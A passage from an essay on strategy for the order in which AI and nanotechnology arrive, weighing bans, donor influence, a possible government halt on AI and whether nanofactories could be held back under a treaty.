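Changing which technology comes first may be less hopeless than Bostrom's 2002 paper suggests. He doubted that bans would work, especially for technologies that don't need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. AI currently needs large plants to make its chips, so by his criterion it is the easier of the two to restrict for now. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. The governments of the United States and China could change the order if they acted together.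 Most companies, researchers and donors can only try to persuade them.

Donors have much more influence over nanotechnology than over AI, because the nanotechnology field is so small. Extra funding would not put nanotechnology ahead of AI unless AI development were halted, but it could affect how soon nanotechnology arrived during or after a halt. Snodin's advice not to speed it up makes sense in this situation, since a funder who waits can still pay for faster progress later.

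Governments might be able to choose the order if they halted AI. They would then have to decide whether to build nanofactories during the halt or hold them back as well. On the illustrative numbers, they should hold them back unless they expected nanofactories to make the later arrival of AI much safer. But they might be unable to hold them back. CBN placed its first carbon atoms in a private laboratory, and monitoring under a treaty that covered only chip factories and data centres would not have detected the work.
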